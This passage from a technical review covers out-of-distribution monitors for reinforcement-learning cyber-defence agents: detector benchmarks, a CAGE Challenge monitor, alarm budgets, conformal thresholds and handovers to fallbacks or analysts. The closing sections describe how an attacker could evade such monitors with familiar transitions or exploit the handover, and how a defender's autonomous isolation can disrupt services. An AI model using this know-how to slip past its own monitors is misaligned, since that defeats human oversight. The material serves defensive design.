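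The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed episode scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| Task | Image features inside the encoder | Embedding used for planning | True state | Planning embedding after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Move between two rooms | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
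| Move a cube with a robot arm | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.69 |

With 200 episodes, a score near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.04, so the planning embedding did no better than guessing on any of the three tasks. The encoder's last steps lost information that was present earlier.

Fang and colleagues attribute the weak warning signal to the way LeWM prevents collapse. Its training pushes the overall distribution of embeddings towards a bell curve, which stops them from shrinking to a point but doesn't determine which states end up close together. Ramamurthy and Dhir's transport stage also constrains the overall distribution, so it might weaken the signal too, although Fang and colleagues didn't test it.

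The repair adds a loss that compares distances between pairs of states:

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\big(d_Z(i,j)-d_P(i,j)\big)^2.$$

Here $d_P$ is the distance between two states in the image features and $d_Z$ is their distance in the planning embedding, each divided by its batch average. If two states are twice the average distance apart in the features but half the average apart in the embedding, the pair adds $(2-0.5)^2=2.25$ to the sum. A second new term replaces LeWM's test for the bell curve with one based on optimal transport.

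After the repair, the embedding's AUROC for the new model's failures was close to the true state's, which was 0.82, 0.59 and 0.70. The share of successful episodes rose from 45% to 51% for the block, from 58% to 74% for the rooms, and from 48% to 51% for the cube. In the half of the room episodes furthest from the training data, it rose from 41% to 61%.

The gain in the rooms can't be credited to the distance loss alone, because the new bell-curve term by itself reached 74%. The reported spread covers five sets of test episodes but only one training run per model. Fang and colleagues label the half of the episodes that score above the median as out-of-distribution, and they draw the goals from the dataset's own episodes, so their experiment tests rarer states and provides little evidence about states that were absent from training. They prove that nearest-neighbour scores in the two representations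 differ by at most the largest distortion of any distance, but this bound holds only for the states they evaluate.

Someone building a network defender can repeat the measurement with little effort. They would run a set of test episodes, compute the same score on the observation, the node vectors and the final embedding, and compare how well each score predicts a poor return.

### Which detectors notice which faults

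*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compares eight detectors on nine injected faults. A trained policy lands a simulated spacecraft, and the fault begins a third of the way into a 500-step episode. Each detector was trained on 30 normal episodes and tested on 20 episodes per fault. The last column shows the best detector's false alarm rate when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the faulty steps.

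| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on all sensors | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0% |
| Sensors drop to zero at random | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0% |
| Readings shuffled in time | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0% |
| Sudden shift of all readings | Kernel density | 0.997 | 1% |
| Actuator repeats an old action | Kernel density | 0.919 | 51% |
| Movements exaggerated | PEDM | 0.927 | 17% |
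| Exaggeration grows over 200 steps | PEDM | 0.869 | 49% |
| Readings arrive late | PEDM | 0.697 | 85% |
| Movements exaggerated only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 88% |

Time-series features are statistics such as the mean, slope and variance over a recent window. Corrupted readings were easy to detect. The last two faults were hard to detect because each reading still looked normal, and only its relation to the action or to earlier readings was wrong. The nearest equivalents on a network are late alerts and a defensive command that no longer has its usual effect.

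PEDM had the best average AUROC, 0.874, but took an average of 272 of the 334 remaining steps to raise an alarm, counting episodes without an alarm as 334. Its threshold was the highest score in a set of normal data, and most faulty steps scored below it. Time-series features had an average AUROC of 0.839 and needed 49 steps. A builder who selects a detector by AUROC alone could choose one that almost always raises the alarm too late.

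The benchmark also shows that many scores rise during an episode even when nothing is wrong, which can inflate test results. One detector, based on how quickly similar trajectories diverge, had an average AUROC of 0.90 when Mittag and colleagues compared steps after the fault with steps before it, but only 0.54 when they compared each faulty step with the same step of a normal episode. Tests on a network under attack have the same problem, because the attacker usually holds more hosts at step 80 than at step 20.

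All these figures come from one spacecraft policy. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), tests 15 detectors on four kinds of fault in six environments, with ten policies in each. Its new detector, which compares a forward model of the transitions with a backward one, reached an AUROC of 0.958 and a false-alarm rate of 12.8% at 95% detection. But the forward model alone did about as well and raised the alarm sooner, so the paper recommends the simpler version. Averaging the score over the last 20 steps contributed much more (0.040) than taking the action into account (0.010).

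Both main improvements are awkward to use on a network. At one decision every five seconds, 20 steps take 100 seconds, so a short attack may end before the average has risen much. The detector also corrects each score by what is normal at that step of an episode, but a network that runs continuously has no episode start from which to count steps.

Simple statistics are a sensible place to start. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) uses only the mean of an episode and its similarity to a summary of the training data. It reports matching or beating more elaborate detectors with about a 600th of the computation. No detector in the benchmark was best for every fault, which supports the advice in the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) to monitor several signals over both short and long periods.

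### A monitor for a cyber-defence agent

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos, 2025) presents a monitor built for CAGE Challenge 2. The agent is neurosymbolic, meaning it combines learned policies with explicit rules. A behaviour tree, which is a diagram of conditions and actions that the program works through at every step, decides which learned policy to use.

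The monitor takes the raw 52-bit observation, the defender's action and the next observation as input, without an encoder. The researchers call its model a probabilistic neural network, but it is in effect a table of how often each transition occurred. They filled it by running the agent for 10,000 episodes of 100 steps against each of the two scripted attackers, which took about 27 hours per attacker. A transition counts as unfamiliar if its frequency is at or below a threshold $\rho$.

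They then counted how many of 1,000 new episodes, with the same agent and attacker, contained at least one unfamiliar transition.

| Threshold $\rho$ | Meander | B-line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 1 |
| 0.00001 | 1,000 | 782 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With a million recorded transitions, a threshold of 0.00001 presumably corresponds to about ten occurrences. Almost every normal episode contains a transition that rare, so the researchers set the threshold $\rho$ to 0, and the monitor raises an alarm only for transitions absent from the recorded data.

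In the main test, the attacker began as Meander and switched to B-line at a random step. Samaddar and colleagues report that the monitor raised the alarm one step after the switch. The agent then restored the affected host and, one step later, changed to the policy for B-line. Episodes handled this way had between zero and two unfamiliar transitions. When the agent changed policy without restoring the host, the network kept entering unfamiliar states. When the researchers removed the B-line policy and its table to make B-line unknown, the monitor still detected the switch promptly, but many more transitions per episode were unfamiliar because the agent had no suitable policy to change to.

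This is the most direct evidence that a monitor can work for a network defender. Having no encoder protects the monitor from feature collapse, but also means it doesn't generalise at all. Adding a host changes the length of the observation, which makes every transition new, and changing the policy requires a new table. The test used a simulator and an abrupt switch between two very different scripts. An attacker who uses only familiar transitions, perhaps at a slower pace, would probably cause few alarms. The paper doesn't report what share of unfamiliar steps the monitor catches.

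### The alarm budget

Suppose a defender makes one decision every five seconds, or 17,280 a day, and one state in 1,000 is unfamiliar. Suppose also that its detector catches 90% of unfamiliar states and raises a false alarm in 1% of familiar ones.

| | States per day | Alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 17 | 16 |
| Familiar | 17,263 | 173 |
| Total | 17,280 | 188 |

An alarm goes off about every eight minutes, and only about 8% of alarms are correct. For half of them to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.09%. At the 12.8% false alarm rate from the follow-up benchmark, there would be about 2,200 false alarms a day, or one every 39 seconds.

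The cyber-defence monitor looks much better by this measure. Against Meander, 1.5% of normal 100-step episodes contained an alarm. A day has 173 periods of that length, so about 2.6 of them would contain an alarm. But the simulator had no users, and real users' changing habits would produce many new but harmless transitions.

False alarms tend to come in bursts, because a backup or a busy hour lasts for many steps, so requiring three alarms in a row helps less than it would if errors were independent. With independent errors, the false alarm rate would drop from 1% to 0.0001% and the detection rate only from 90% to 73%, with a delay of ten seconds. Grouping consecutive alarms into one incident reduces the number that people have to read, but doesn't make the alarms more accurate.

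A correct alarm shows only that the state is unfamiliar, and the policy may still act well there. If it would have acted well in half of those states, handing over control can help in only about 4% of alarms.

### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods set the threshold so that the false alarm rate is provably at most $\alpha$. The builder collects scores from $n$ familiar states that the detector didn't train on, sorts them in ascending order, and uses the one at rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ as the threshold. With 999 scores and $\alpha=0.01$, this is the 990th. The score of another familiar state is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has at most a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold.

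The proof works for any detector and any distribution of scores, but it requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old and new scores is equally likely. It doesn't guarantee that a detector is useful, since one that outputs random numbers also meets the 1% limit but catches only 1% of unfamiliar states. It also doesn't guarantee that most alarms are correct, because the limit still permits the 173 false alarms in the budget.

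Limiting false alarms to one a day requires $\alpha=1/17{,}280$ and at least 17,279 calibration scores. With exactly 17,279 scores, the threshold is the highest score. A threshold this strict can delay alarms, as PEDM's results in the benchmark show.

Consecutive steps on a network are also not exchangeable, because each state resembles the one before. One solution is to calibrate on whole episodes, using the highest score in each. With 999 independent episodes, this method can guarantee that at most 1% of new normal episodes contain an alarm. In their review of earlier detectors, Mittag and colleagues note that Prashant and colleagues (2025) have combined conformal guarantees with a learned model of transitions.

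The proof no longer applies when the data change, because it assumes that new scores come from the same distribution as the calibration scores. For example, if new software changes the users' traffic so that 5% of normal scores exceed the old threshold, the detector raises about 860 false alarms a day. Recalibrating on recent data restores the alarm rate if conditions have settled. But if an intruder was active during the recalibration, the detector will use a higher threshold and classify the intrusion as normal.

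### What follows an alarm

A handover is worthwhile if the benefit from correct alarms exceeds the harm from false ones. Let $p$ be the share of alarms that are correct, $B$ the average loss that the handover prevents in an unfamiliar state, and $c$ its average cost in a familiar one. The condition is

$$pB>(1-p)\,c.$$

With the 8% from the budget, $B$ must exceed 11 times $c$. In CAGE Challenge 2 an unnecessary Restore loses one point, so each correct alarm would have to prevent a loss of more than 11 points, slightly more than the penalty for one step with a disrupted operational server.

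Waiting does almost no harm after a false alarm, but during an attack it lets the attacker act unopposed every five seconds. If the operational server is already down, waiting for a minute (12 steps) loses 120 points. *BlueSTAR* (2026) describes the breach that Hugging Face disclosed in July 2026, in which AI agents carried out thousands of actions at machine speed.

A fixed playbook, such as restoring or isolating the affected host, is fast and easy to inspect, but every false alarm interrupts somebody's work. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) reports that one trained defender in CAGE Challenge 4 avoids the Restore action, possibly because it can make services unavailable to users. In *SecODD*, Kang, Yun and Choi (2026) describe a hypothetical case where a defender detects mass renaming of files on an important server, assumes ransomware and isolates the server.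 The renaming is part of an approved migration, and the isolation stops a service for customers. They propose defining in advance which actions the defender may take on which machines, at what times and with what data. If information about planned changes is missing or outdated, the defender may only advise.

Switching to another policy worked for Samaddar and colleagues because they had one for the new attacker. But a second policy has its own training distribution, and the state that triggered the alarm may lie outside that too. If both policies use the same encoder, neither can distinguish states that the encoder merges. The switching rule can also be wrong, as when the Cardiff defender misidentified a slowed Meander attacker as B-line.

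Calling an analyst brings in knowledge that the defender lacks, such as the approved migration, but takes time. If the analyst needs ten minutes, 120 steps pass, more than a whole episode of the challenge, and something still has to control the defence in the meantime. Checking 188 alarms a day for five minutes each would take almost 16 hours. *PocketAgents* (2026) notes that security teams already struggle with false alarms and with attackers who move faster than manual triage. Kang, Yun and Choi therefore treat human oversight as something to measure: the probability that a qualified person can override the defender within a set time, estimated from logs and drills. (They illustrate their framework with scenarios and haven't measured it in an operating security centre.)

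The defender could combine these responses by taking a small, reversible step at once, such as isolating one user machine, and calling an analyst before taking any action that affects a whole subnet.

### Testing the fallback and the handover

The fallback takes over in the states least like those the policy was trained on, so good results from ordinary starting states are weak evidence that it will work. A builder should save the simulator states in which the detector raises an alarm, start the fallback from them with the attacker still active, and compare its losses with those of the original policy. The saved states should include unfinished actions, such as a restoration still running. Samaddar and colleagues' comparison with and without Restore shows that the order of steps during a handover can determine whether it succeeds.

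Kang, Yun and Choi also require a rehearsed way to undo every reversible action. If a rehearsal fails or takes too long, the defender loses its authority to act alone until it passes a new test. They want operators to be able to halt the defender through at least two independent channels. But an attack on the network continues after the defender is halted, so a halt also needs a fallback.

An attacker who can cause alarms can exploit the handover. Frequent false alarms use up the analysts' time and may lead them to raise the alarm threshold. A fixed playbook is predictable, and if it restores or isolates machines, the attacker can trigger it to interrupt the organisation's services. If the fallback is weaker than the policy, the attacker may also cause an alarm to force the handover.

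Limiting the number of disruptive automatic actions per hour reduces this damage, but the builder must then decide what the defender does when it reaches the limit, because the attacker may be waiting for that moment. The builder must also decide when to return control to the policy. If a single familiar state is enough, control can pass back and forth every few steps, and neither the policy nor the fallback completes its response. To test the system, the builder could train an attacker in the simulator with a reward for causing handovers, and compare the defender's total losses with the detector on and off.
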